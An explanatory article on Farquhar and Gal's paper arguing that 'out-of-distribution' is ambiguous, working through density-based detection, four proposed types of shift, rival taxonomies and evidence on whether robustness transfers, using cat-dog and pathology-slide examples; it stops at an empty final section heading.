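# Farquhar and Gal's "What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not"

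## The paper and the definition it criticises

*What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022) is a short conceptual paper on machine learning by Sebastian Farquhar and Yarin Gal. They presented it as a poster at the NeurIPS 2022 Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. Gal heads OATML, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group, according to his University of Oxford page. Farquhar earned his doctorate under Gal and joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022, according to OATML's page on Farquhar.

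Researchers want models that cope with "out-of-distribution" (OOD) data, a loose term for data that do not come from the distribution a model learned from. In "What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not", Farquhar and Gal argue that the term is ambiguous, and that people therefore risk believing they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. In their abstract, they criticise one standard definition, which they call difference-in-distribution, separate four types of OOD data that they consider meaningful, and offer a template for stating which shifts a piece of research covers.

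### One classifier, two aims

Suppose developers are building a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. They collect labelled photographs and assume that each example, a photograph x with its label y, is a random draw from one fixed probability distribution, p_train(x, y), called the training distribution. This distribution determines how often cats appear, which breeds and backgrounds are common, and how likely each label is for a given photograph. The developers have no explicit description of it, only samples. When they measure accuracy on photographs held back from training, they learn how well the program does on other photographs from the same distribution.

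Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is later used on. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains some forms of it using cats and dogs. If the training pictures are photographs and the later ones are cartoons, the inputs have changed but the correct label for any given picture has not, which statisticians call covariate shift. If cats become more common but look the same as before, the change is called label shift. Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, as happens with the name for a soft drink from one part of the United States to another.

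A photograph of an airplane involves a different kind of shift, called a semantic shift, in which the classes themselves change, so that some inputs have no correct label among those the model knows. The cat-and-dog program can only answer "cat" or "dog", and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a classifier may confidently misclassify the airplane.

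The developers want the system to answer "cat" for the cartoon cat, which would be OOD generalization, meaning correct outputs on OOD inputs. For the airplane, they want the system to decline to answer. This requires OOD detection, which means recognising OOD inputs so that the system can reject or flag them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) presents detection followed by abstention as the simplest way to deal with unseen kinds of input. But if cartoons count as OOD, a detector that works correctly rejects all of them, including those the classifier would have got right.

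The field has never settled whether cartoons count as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, defines OOD data as data whose labels are outside the set the model was trained on. By that definition, the airplane is OOD but the cartoon cat is not. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis written three years after Farquhar and Gal's poster, still reports two usages, one that reserves the term for entirely new classes and another that extends it to shifts of style, context or domain.

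### Any difference at all

Difference-in-distribution looks like a way out of this quarrel, since it covers everything. The abstract names the definition without writing it as a formula. The natural formal reading is that test data are OOD whenever

p_test(x, y) ≠ p_train(x, y).

Definitions of this kind are easy to find in published papers. *Explanation Shift* (2023) calls a new dataset out-of-distribution if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, without specifying how different the distributions must be. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), which studies language models, describes OOD generalization broadly as a model's behaviour when training and test data differ in distribution. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) uses notation that is broader than the idea it is meant to express. It writes semantic shift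 as P(Y) ≠ P'(Y), an inequality that also holds when only the proportions of the known classes change.

The examples below illustrate the abstract's claim that such a definition is too broad, but they are not taken from Farquhar and Gal.

Suppose the classifier gets 95% of cats right and 85% of dogs. On an even mix of the two, its accuracy is 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 85% = 90.0%. If the mix then shifts to 51% cats and 49% dogs, with the cats and dogs themselves unchanged, the two distributions are unequal, so the whole new collection is an "OOD" dataset. However, accuracy rises slightly, to 0.51 × 95% + 0.49 × 85% = 90.1%.

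Keeping only the photographs from the original even mix that the classifier gets wrong also produces a different distribution, and accuracy on it is 0%. But it contains no new kinds of input, such as cartoons, airplanes or unfamiliar breeds, because all of its pictures come from the original data, where they made up a tenth of the total.

A test distribution can mix the classifier's successes and errors in any proportion, and the accuracy is the share of successes. The mix matches the training distribution only if it has 90% successes and the examples are drawn at their original rates. Mixes with 30% and 100% successes are both OOD, yet the classifier's accuracy is 30% on the first and 100% on the second. "Accuracy on OOD data" is therefore undefined until the other distribution is specified.

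Setting a threshold so that only large differences count has some merit. One standard measure, total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. "The classifier is right" is an event, so accuracy cannot change by more than this distance. The 50/50 and 51/49 mixes are 0.01 apart, so accuracy can differ by at most one percentage point between them. The original data and the classifier's errors are 0.9 apart, and accuracy falls by the full 90 points.

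But the distance only caps the loss, so even a large distance is compatible with no loss at all. In *Projection and Projectability*, a philosophical chapter on dataset shift, Corfield imagines a task of recognising handwritten digits in which the top left pixel has no bearing on the answer. That pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images. The distance between the two distributions is then at least 0.6, but if nothing else has changed, a classifier that ignores the pixel will do exactly as well as before. Recognising that the difference is harmless takes background knowledge about digits, which comparing the two input distributions doesn't provide. Corfield also observes that if "input" includes the time and place of observation, all learning faces covariate shift, because a photograph taken tomorrow, for example, was not taken when the training set was collected.

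The definition is so broad that no model can be robust to all the OOD data it covers. In an extreme example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. The classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 10%, and inspecting the pictures can't reveal the change. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) argues more generally that for any training distribution, there is some target distribution on which learning from the training data makes predictions worse, and that the only way to avoid this is not to learn. The notes conclude that we must restrict the possible target distributions before discussing OOD generalization, for example to those within some divergence of the training distribution.

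A related difficulty for detection is that difference-in-distribution is a property of whole collections, whereas a detector usually has to judge one input at a time. Suppose a detector sees a single picture, drawn with equal chance from the 50/50 mix or the 51/49 mix, and has to identify which mix it came from. Its best policy is to answer "51/49" for every cat and "50/50" for every dog, which is correct 50.5% of the time. It can't do better because any individual cat or dog could have come from either mix.

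### Why low probability does not rescue the definition

An obvious fix is to use probability density to define OOD for single inputs instead of collections. The developers train a second model to estimate p(x), the density of the training distribution at each possible input, and call an input OOD if its density is low. They reason that the classifier was trained on few examples from low-density regions, so there is little reason to be confident in its predictions there.

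Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, a paper at the same workshop, show with one-dimensional data why this fails. Let the training data come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the density model has learned it perfectly. The new data come from N(0, ε²), which has the same centre but, for small ε, much less spread. The log-density that the model assigns to a point x is

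log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2.

To get its average over a dataset, replace x² by its average, which is 1 for the training data and ε² for the new data:

- training data: −½ log 2π − ½
- new data: −½ log 2π − ε²/2

With ε = 0.1 these come to about −1.42 and −0.92. The new data have the higher average density, so by the proposed test they look more typical of the training distribution than the training data do. (Zhang and Wischik print the constant ½ log 2π with a plus sign. This is a slip, and it does not affect the comparison, because the constant is the same on both lines.)

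The model is correct here, so a better model would not help. The effect also occurs outside toy data. Zhang and Wischik were responding to a well-known result by Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher scores to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to new images from CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the SVHN images "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance, much as the narrow normal distribution sits inside the wide one.

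A region can have high density even if it contains no training examples. Zhang and Wischik say this seems odd because our intuitions break down in high dimensions. The density of a normal distribution is always highest at its centre, but with thousands of dimensions there is so little volume near the centre that almost no samples land there. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution with that many dimensions lie in a thin shell about 55 units (the square root of 3,072) from the centre.

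Comparing two densities does work, according to Farquhar and Gal. If the new data come from a known distribution p_out and the training data from p_in, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical theorem of statistics, shows that the best test uses the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x). For any fixed rate of false alarms, no other test misses fewer of the new points. In the example with ε = 0.1, the ratio exceeds 1 for points within about 0.22 of zero. Flagging those points catches about 97% of the new data but also wrongly flags about 17% of the training data. The training density is highest at these points, so the best rule is the reverse of the seemingly obvious one, which flags points where the training density is low.

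If the new distribution is instead N(5, 1), it has the same spread as the training distribution but a centre five units away. The ratio then exceeds 1 for every point above 2.5, so the best detector flags large values and does not flag the middle. The training data is the same in both cases, so detection, like accuracy, is not well defined until someone specifies the second distribution.

In practice p_out is rarely available, and Zhang and Wischik argue that many detection methods implicitly replace it with a proxy, which is a guess about what inputs will turn up. Some use a large collection of miscellaneous images. Others use a formula based on how well an image compresses, or training images with the content scrambled and the background left intact. The density test also relies on a proxy, because the likelihood ratio reduces to it when p_out is constant over all inputs.

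They go further than Farquhar and Gal's abstract requires, and not everyone will agree with them. Because "semantics" is hard to define rigorously, they prefer to treat OOD detection as telling one domain from another, and to count as meaningful whichever features the proxy lacks. This is tidy, but it makes the house numbers and the airplane OOD only relative to a chosen alternative. Under OpenOOD's definition by labels, the classifier's task alone determines whether they are OOD. That definition seems more useful when the classes are crisp, as cats and dogs are, but it doesn't help with a shift that leaves the classes unchanged.

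Geometry doesn't provide a natural boundary either. One could define an input as in-distribution if it lies between training examples, so that the model only has to interpolate. Guerin and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, cite earlier work showing that images almost never meet this definition, even ordinary test images from the same source as the training data. They conclude that only the training data are unambiguously in-distribution, and that anyone who builds an OOD test set has to make subjective choices.

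### The reply that a broad term is harmless

One could accept all of this and still keep the definition. Perhaps "OOD" is an umbrella term like "vehicle", which covers both bicycles and oil tankers without causing problems, and the criticism is too demanding.

That is right for some purposes. A developer who warns that a model will face OOD data may mean only that the accuracy measured on held-back photographs is no longer guaranteed. The warning is true under any difference, even a harmless one. Another such purpose is monitoring. University of Pennsylvania lecture notes on distribution shift describe statistical tests for whether two sets of samples came from the same unknown distribution. This is difference-in-distribution applied to collections, where it makes sense. Guerin and colleagues likewise allow that a definition at the level of distributions could help to spot a decline in performance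 over time, but they note that most work on OOD detection studies a different problem.

Even here, someone has to work out whether a detected change matters. In a batch of 10,000 new photographs, a shift from 50% to 51% cats is already about two standard errors, roughly the point at which a conventional test detects a difference. With a million photographs, the test would detect a far smaller shift.

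"OOD" is harmless as an umbrella term until researchers attach a result to it. Claims such as "this method improves accuracy on OOD data" and "this monitor detects OOD inputs" rest on the few datasets that the researchers happened to use, but they sound as if they apply to everything the term covers. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers tested most detectors on a standard set of datasets that differed from the training data in arbitrary ways, with no clear account of what makes a good OOD dataset, and that the best methods already had near-perfect scores. A reader who takes "OOD" to mean any difference from the training data will conclude from those scores that the problem is nearly solved, even though the detectors were tested on only a few datasets.

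## The four kinds of out-of-distribution data

Farquhar and Gal propose replacing the broad term "out-of-distribution" with four narrower ones: transformed-distributions, related-distributions, complement-distributions and synthetic-distributions. Their abstract names these types without defining them, so the definitions below and the type given for each dataset are interpretations based on the names.

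A medical example can illustrate all four kinds. Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by examining thin, stained slices of lymph node under a microscope. Suppose Hospital A scans its slides, cuts the scans into small square patches, and uses only these patches to train a classifier that labels each patch "tumour" or "no tumour".

### Transformed-distributions

Testers can create a new distribution of pairs (T(x), y) by applying a known operation T, such as a blur that imitates a slightly out-of-focus microscope, to each patch x from the training distribution and keeping its old label y. Because the operation is explicit, they can make as much of this data as they like from patches they have already labelled, and they can adjust the strength of the blur.

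The classifier should still classify a blurred image correctly, since a tumour out of focus is still a tumour. This assumes that blurring doesn't change the label, which makes it a covariate shift or, in the notation of Mukhoti and colleagues, p_train(y|x) = p_ood(y|x) with p_train(x) ≠ p_ood(x). But if the blur is strong enough to turn a tumour patch and a healthy patch into the same pink smear, nobody could recover their labels from the images, even though the stored labels still differ, and the classifier would do better to abstain.

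ImageNet-C is the best-known dataset of this kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it in 2019 by adding noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Models trained only on the clean photographs had no examples of such damage in their training data.

Many newer models have trained on images with the kinds of damage found in ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found such images in LAION, a vast set of images scraped from the web. They also measured FID, a distance between two image collections based on features extracted by a neural network. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and their replacement benchmark, which uses odder distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. ImageNet-C is a much weaker test of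 unfamiliar data for a model trained on LAION than for one trained on ImageNet. The type therefore describes a relation between two datasets. If Hospital A's scanner often slipped out of focus while scanning the training slides, blurred patches are in-distribution for its classifier.

### Related-distributions

Suppose Hospital B now wants to use the classifier. Its patients, staining technicians and slide scanner are all different from Hospital A's. Its slides are new data from a second source that shares the task and most of the structure of the first, so no one can produce them by transforming Hospital A's slides.

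*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects 10 datasets with shifts of roughly this sort, such as between hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries or product reviewers. The tumour example is a simplified version of one of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, which has about 456,000 patches from five hospitals. Earlier research on similar data suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals.

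They describe the data as a mixture of domains, where each domain d (here, a hospital) has its own distribution P_d:

p_train = Σ_d q_d^train P_d and p_test = Σ_d q_d^test P_d

The weights q_d give each domain's share of the data. In domain generalization, the test domains have zero weight in training, as with Hospital B. In subpopulation shift, the test domains all occur in training but in different proportions, and the aim is usually to do well on the domain where the model performs worst. For example, a model that recognised land use in satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas but only 32.8% accurate in Africa, which had far fewer training images.

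Hospital B's doctors will want the classifier to answer correctly rather than abstain, because one that abstains on every patch from a new hospital is useless to them. It can do this only if the features that mark a tumour at Hospital A also mark one at Hospital B, and if it has learned those features rather than ones specific to Hospital A. To keep the problem solvable, Koh and colleagues chose training and test domains that resemble each other, and they put several domains in each training set so that a method could learn which features vary between domains.

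The classifier in the example lacks that second advantage. If all of Hospital A's slides have the same purple tint, the training data contain no evidence about whether the tint matters. Slides from a second and third hospital would provide some evidence.

A new source does not always reduce accuracy, either. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues kept only datasets where the shift caused a substantial drop. They examined but left out real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including some in autonomous driving and policing data. WILDS therefore contains only harmful related shifts, and the size of its drops is a poor guide to how much accuracy models generally lose on a new source.

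### Complement-distributions

In set theory, the complement of a set is everything outside it. On this reading, a complement-distribution supplies inputs from outside what the training distribution covers. The obvious formal definition, the region where p_train(x) = 0, is hard to use because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so its complement is empty. Low density is not a workable substitute, for the reason Zhang and Wischik gave.

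*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on a family of interpretable models, contrasts sampling from a restricted part of the population with sampling that reaches everything but leaves some regions badly under-represented. Only the first leaves a true complement, a part of the population that the sampling cannot reach. The two can look identical in a finite dataset. For example, if a rare tumour makes up one patch in a million, a training set of 100,000 patches has about a 90% chance of containing none.

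Researchers mostly get around this by defining the complement through classes, as with the airplane shown to the cat-and-dog program. The tumour classifier shows a weakness in that approach. Suppose all the tumours in training were spreading breast cancer, and a new lymph node contains lymphoma, a cancer of the lymph cells themselves. If the classes are "breast cancer" and "normal tissue", lymphoma is a new class. But the hospital's labels are "tumour" and "no tumour", which cover every input, so no input would ever count as outside. Lymphoma's correct label is "tumour", but the classifier should still pass this case to a pathologist because it is clearly outside what the training data cover.

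A system can abstain at the right moments only if it can measure some difference between unfamiliar and familiar inputs. A popular approach, which Li, Lu and colleagues criticise, is to train an ordinary classifier and then check its confidence or internal features for signs that an input is unfamiliar. But the features that distinguish breast cancer from healthy tissue, for example, may not reveal lymphoma if lymphoma resembles healthy tissue in those features.

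In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri write that detection works reasonably well in practice, although earlier theoretical results were highly pessimistic. They work out when detection is learnable, and they distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of training data suffices for every case under consideration, from a weaker non-uniform kind, where the amount needed may depend on the case.

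Test sets for this type are hard to build because nobody can draw a random sample of all the things a model has never seen. Researchers instead pick another dataset and treat it as unfamiliar. *In or Out?* (2023) examined this practice for models trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found that in some popular test sets, more than half the images contained objects from those classes. In Places, a dataset of scenes, 59.5% did. A perfect detector would therefore flag only 40.5% of the Places images and appear to miss the rest. The replacement dataset, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and its makers checked each image for stray ImageNet objects.

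### Synthetic-distributions

The last type is data from an artificial source. Hospital A might use an image generator to produce synthetic tissue patches, perhaps to test the classifier on tumours too rare to collect. BROAD, a benchmark of 12 sets of images unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet, includes two generated sets. One comes from BigGAN, which generates images of a given class, and the other from Stable Diffusion, which generates them from text descriptions.

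Whether the classifier should answer or abstain depends on what the generator produced. It should answer "tumour" for a convincing picture of a tumour, but a patch with cells of an impossible shape may have no correct answer, even if the generator's instructions included the word "tumour". Using the instruction as the label assumes that the generator followed it and reproduced the details a pathologist would look for, which someone has to check.

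Statisticians and machine-learning researchers also apply "synthetic" to datasets that they simulate from equations. Here the labels are beyond doubt, because the designer wrote the rule that produces them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) cites an example from work on invariant risk minimization, a training method meant to find relationships that hold across environments. A number E sets the environment, and each arrow means "the value on the left comes from the formula on the right":

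- X_inv ← N(0, E²)
- Y ← X_inv + N(0, E²)
- X_sp ← Y + N(0, 1)

The task is to predict Y. The best prediction from X_inv alone is X_inv itself, whatever E is. The best prediction from X_sp alone is X_sp times 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 0.67 times X_sp when E = 1 and 0.995 times X_sp when E = 10. A method that relies on X_sp has learned a rule that goes wrong when the environment changes, and the designer knows this before running anything. No one is that certain about which features of hospital slides are stable. However, the equations are less realistic than the slides because they leave out most of what makes tissue difficult.

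### Overlaps and gaps

The types can overlap, at least on these readings. A blurred photograph is transformed data, but it is also artificial, and Koh and colleagues describe the shifts in ImageNet-C as synthetic. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) defines a synthetic distribution as any rule that takes a sample of data and returns a probability distribution to draw new data from. Such a rule could reweight the sample so that every class is equally common, or impose a symmetry on it. Under that definition, transforming the training patches and drawing from the results would be one way of making synthetic data.

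Synthetic data can also stand in for a complement. Real unfamiliar data are often unavailable, so Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, have a large language model write substitutes for use in tasks such as detecting toxic comments. This text is synthetic but serves as a complement, so it seems best to treat the four names as labels that can apply together.

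Adversarial examples are the most awkward case. An attacker takes a patch x with label y and searches for a small change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes the classifier's error as large as possible:

x′ = x + δ, where δ maximises loss(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A pathologist would see no difference between x′ and x, so the label stays the same and the classifier should still get it right. In this respect, adversarial images resemble a transformed distribution. But δ depends on the classifier f, whereas blur is the same operation for every classifier. If Hospital A retrains its classifier, the attacker computes new changes, and the test distribution changes too. Good results on a fixed set of altered patches are therefore weak evidence about results on the next set. BROAD puts adversarial images in a separate category from corruptions, which is probably wise.

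BROAD also has a category that fits none of the four types well: photographs of objects from more than one known class, where each object is familiar and only the combination is new. Subpopulation shift also fits poorly. If Hospital A begins to see more elderly patients, the source is the same, nobody has altered the slides, and the training data already included elderly patients. Stretching "related" to include this shift would also include a change from 50% to 51% cats, so the type would have the same problem it was meant to solve.

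Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, face the same ambiguity but have handled it differently. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the broad meaning of OOD as any mismatch between training and deployment, and adds a second label for what changed: the starting conditions, the observations, how actions affect the environment, or the rewards. This removes the ambiguity only if people use the second label.

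### Kinds or degrees

A more basic doubt is that out-of-distribution data may not divide neatly into kinds. The IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD) paper compares the problem to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and no single grain marks the point where the heap ends. Some images classed as outside the known classes have content very close to images inside them, so any sharp line will look arbitrary. IS-OOD instead sorts test images into subsets by how far they have shifted from the training data.

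A list of types leaves out how severe a shift is. A claim that a tumour classifier "handles blur", for example, means little without the amount of blur. Li, Klein and colleagues set the five strengths of their distortions so that accuracy ran from nearly perfect to chance, with either people or a standard vision model reduced to guessing at the highest strength. The type of shift is the same throughout, but a model should answer when the distortion is mild and perhaps abstain when it is severe.

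But a measure of degree has to specify what it measures. IS-OOD separately measures the shift in what an image depicts and in how it looks, by splitting image features with the help of language, so its scale already distinguishes between kinds. A single score for a patch's distance from the training data would give a heavily blurred breast tumour and a sharp picture of lymphoma the same number if they were equally far away, although better focus would help only with the first. Degrees are best used within a kind, and the measured amounts then depend on which features the researchers chose.

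### Two rival divisions

IS-OOD's two quantities come from an older division into covariate and semantic shift. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use this division to organise five research problems that had developed separately: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection. They sort these by whether the method looks for covariate or semantic shift, whether the normal data have one class or several, whether the system must also classify the normal inputs, and whether it receives all the data at once, as in outlier detection, or trains first and receives new inputs later.

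The division is useful mainly because it shows whether the known labels still apply. For Yang and colleagues, this normally determines whether a model should answer or abstain, but the desired response also depends on the model's job. In factory inspection, for example, a scratched part is still the same part, so the shift is covariate, but the system's purpose is to flag such parts.

Covariate shift is also a very large category. Yang and colleagues include adversarial examples, changes of domain and changes of style, so it covers a patch that an attacker has altered, a patch from Hospital B and a blurred patch.

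Ye and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, cut the territory along another line. They consider features z that accompany the label without causing it, such as the scanner that photographed a slide. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has values of z that occur in only one of the two, and correlation shift measures how far the link between z and the label y changes where both have data:

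D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

S is the set of values where either p(z) or q(z) is zero, and T is the set where neither is.

Suppose Hospital A photographs half its patches on a new scanner, which it reserves for suspicious cases, and half on an old one. Tumours appear in 90% of patches from the new scanner and 10% from the old. A classifier could ignore the tissue and be right 90% of the time using only the scanner's colours. Hospital B uses the same two scanners equally but assigns slides to them at random, so tumours appear in 50% of patches from each, and the same shortcut is right half the time. D_div = 0, because both hospitals use the same scanners, and D_cor = 0.4. If Hospital B instead photographed everything on a third model of scanner, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be 0.

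The other two divisions make the first of these failures easy to miss. Both versions of Hospital B count as "related" under the four types and as "covariate" under the other scheme. Yet they need different remedies. The third scanner calls for experience with more scanners, while the random assignment calls for breaking a false association in data the hospital already has. Diversity and correlation shift assume a fixed set of labels, though, so they are of little help with new classes. Using them also requires deciding which features are mere accompaniments.

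| Case | Four types (a reading) | Yang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred patches, none in training | Transformed | Covariate | Diversity |
| Hospital B, with a new scanner | Related | Covariate | Diversity |
| Hospital B, with scanners assigned at random | Related | Covariate | Correlation |
| Lymphoma, where the classes are "breast cancer" and "normal tissue" | Complement | Semantic | Not covered |

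The top two rows differ only in the column for the four types, and that difference matters when planning a test. Hospital A can immediately blur its own patches at every strength and add them to the training set, but it cannot add Hospital B's slides until Hospital B sends some.

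## Whether progress on one kind carries over to another

Hospital A can blur its own patches, so it might train its classifier to cope with blur and hope that this also prepares the classifier for data from Hospital B. If this usually worked, Farquhar and Gal's warning about using "OOD" for several kinds of data would matter little. Many of the experiments that test this date from 2020 to 2023, so their scores apply to the networks of those years.

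### From altered images to new sources

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They call a shift "synthetic" if it was made by modifying existing images, and "natural" if the images are unmodified. Most of their synthetic shifts, such as blur, noise and simulated fog, are therefore transformed-distributions on the reading given earlier. Their natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

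Raw accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, because a better model tends to do better on everything. Suppose one model falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but the first has lost much less. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to models with no special robustness training, which predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is whatever it achieves beyond that prediction:

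ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

Several training techniques produced substantial effective robustness to corrupted images, but most of them produced little or none on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Robustness to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

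Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains were small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5. One model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, also seemed to help with small changes between neighbouring video frames. On one video test, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than models with the same architecture trained without it.

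Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed the split between synthetic and natural shifts in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They collected ImageNet-R, 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A standard network misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Training the same network on photographs distorted with two techniques, AugMix and DeepAugment, reduced the error on renditions to 53.2%. AugMix chains simple edits at random, and DeepAugment passes each photograph through a second network whose internal workings have been deliberately disturbed. The techniques that helped with artificial corruptions also helped with 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, so training on artificial damage can improve accuracy on real images.

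Data augmentation did not help everywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts in North America, then tested them on pictures that differed in one respect at a time. The standard network's error was 27.2% on new pictures from the same source, 28.6% with an older camera, 28.3% on pictures from 2018, and 56.7% in France. AugMix lowered the French error to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

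The two groups disagree less than they appear to. Taori and colleagues also tested AugMix combined with DeepAugment on ImageNet-R, and measured 11.2 points of effective robustness. Transfer seems to depend on what has changed in the picture. Distorting training images discourages a network from relying on texture, which differs between a photograph of a dog and an embroidered one, but it cannot show the network what a French pharmacy looks like.

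This is also awkward for the four types. Renditions, older cameras and French shops would all count as related-distributions, yet a technique that helped with renditions did almost nothing for French shops. For Hospital A, training on blurred images might well help if Hospital B's scanner is often out of focus, but there is much less reason to expect it to help with a different stain.

Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 15 algorithms designed for OOD generalization with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training examples. Four of their datasets mainly had diversity shift (new values of incidental features, such as an unfamiliar scanner), and three mainly had correlation shift (a changed link between such features and the label). An algorithm scored +1 on a dataset if its accuracy was above the margin of error around ordinary training's accuracy,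 −1 if it was below, and 0 otherwise. Three algorithms had a positive total on the diversity-shift datasets and a negative total on the correlation-shift datasets, two others had the reverse, and none had a positive total on both.

The scoring is crude, though. On Camelyon17, the hospital dataset behind the tumour example, ordinary training reached 94.7% with a margin of 0.1, so an algorithm with 94.9% earned a full point. Both winners on correlation shift earned their only point on Colored MNIST, an artificial set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed between training and test. Invariant risk minimization did best there, with 60.2% against 29.9% for ordinary training, but on a set of face photographs it got 85.4% against ordinary training's 87.2%. These results are good evidence that no algorithm in the group is best everywhere, but weaker evidence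 that an algorithm must do worse on one kind of shift to do better on the other.

### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, provide the best evidence against the warning. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled the axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line's R², the share of variation it explains, was 0.997 for a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Longer training, more training data from the same source, or a different architecture usually moved a model along the line rather than off it.

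On this evidence, a developer who wants better results on shifted data can often get them by improving the model on familiar data. But a tight correlation is compatible with a large drop in accuracy, as a simple model from the same paper illustrates. Let each example have a label y of +1 or −1 and features x drawn from N(μy, σ²I), so that the two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ. A classifier that adds up the features with weights θ, and answers according to the sign of the total, has accuracy

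acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Now let the shift replace μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ with γσ. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so Δ contributes almost nothing to the total. What remains is

Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_familiar).

This is a straight line when both axes are rescaled by Φ⁻¹. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the clouds move closer together but stay the same size. A classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data then has 81.5% on shifted data, one with 95% has 87.5%, and one with 99% has 94.8%. All three lose accuracy, but the classifier that is more accurate on familiar data is always more accurate on shifted data too.

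The derivation also suggests when the line should break. It requires Δ to be independent of the classifier, so an attacker who studies the classifier before choosing the shift can break the line. It also requires the noise covariance to keep its shape. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images. Pretraining can matter too. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

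Camelyon17 is the exception that matters most for Hospital A. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital. Augmenting the training images reduced this spread but did not remove it. Hospital A could therefore infer very little about how its classifier will do at Hospital B from a good score on its own slides.

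Even where the line holds, it does not show that robustness to one shift produces robustness to another. If accuracy in fog and accuracy on re-collected photographs both rise with ordinary accuracy, they will rise together across models, even if no technique for handling fog helps with the photographs. Subtracting β removes this shared trend, which is why Taori and colleagues could find so little transfer in data where accuracies generally rise together. General improvements in a classifier often carry over to shifted data with the same labels, but techniques aimed at one shift help much less dependably with others. The line does not apply to the airplane, because the cat-and-dog program has no correct answer for it.

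### Detectors and what they respond to

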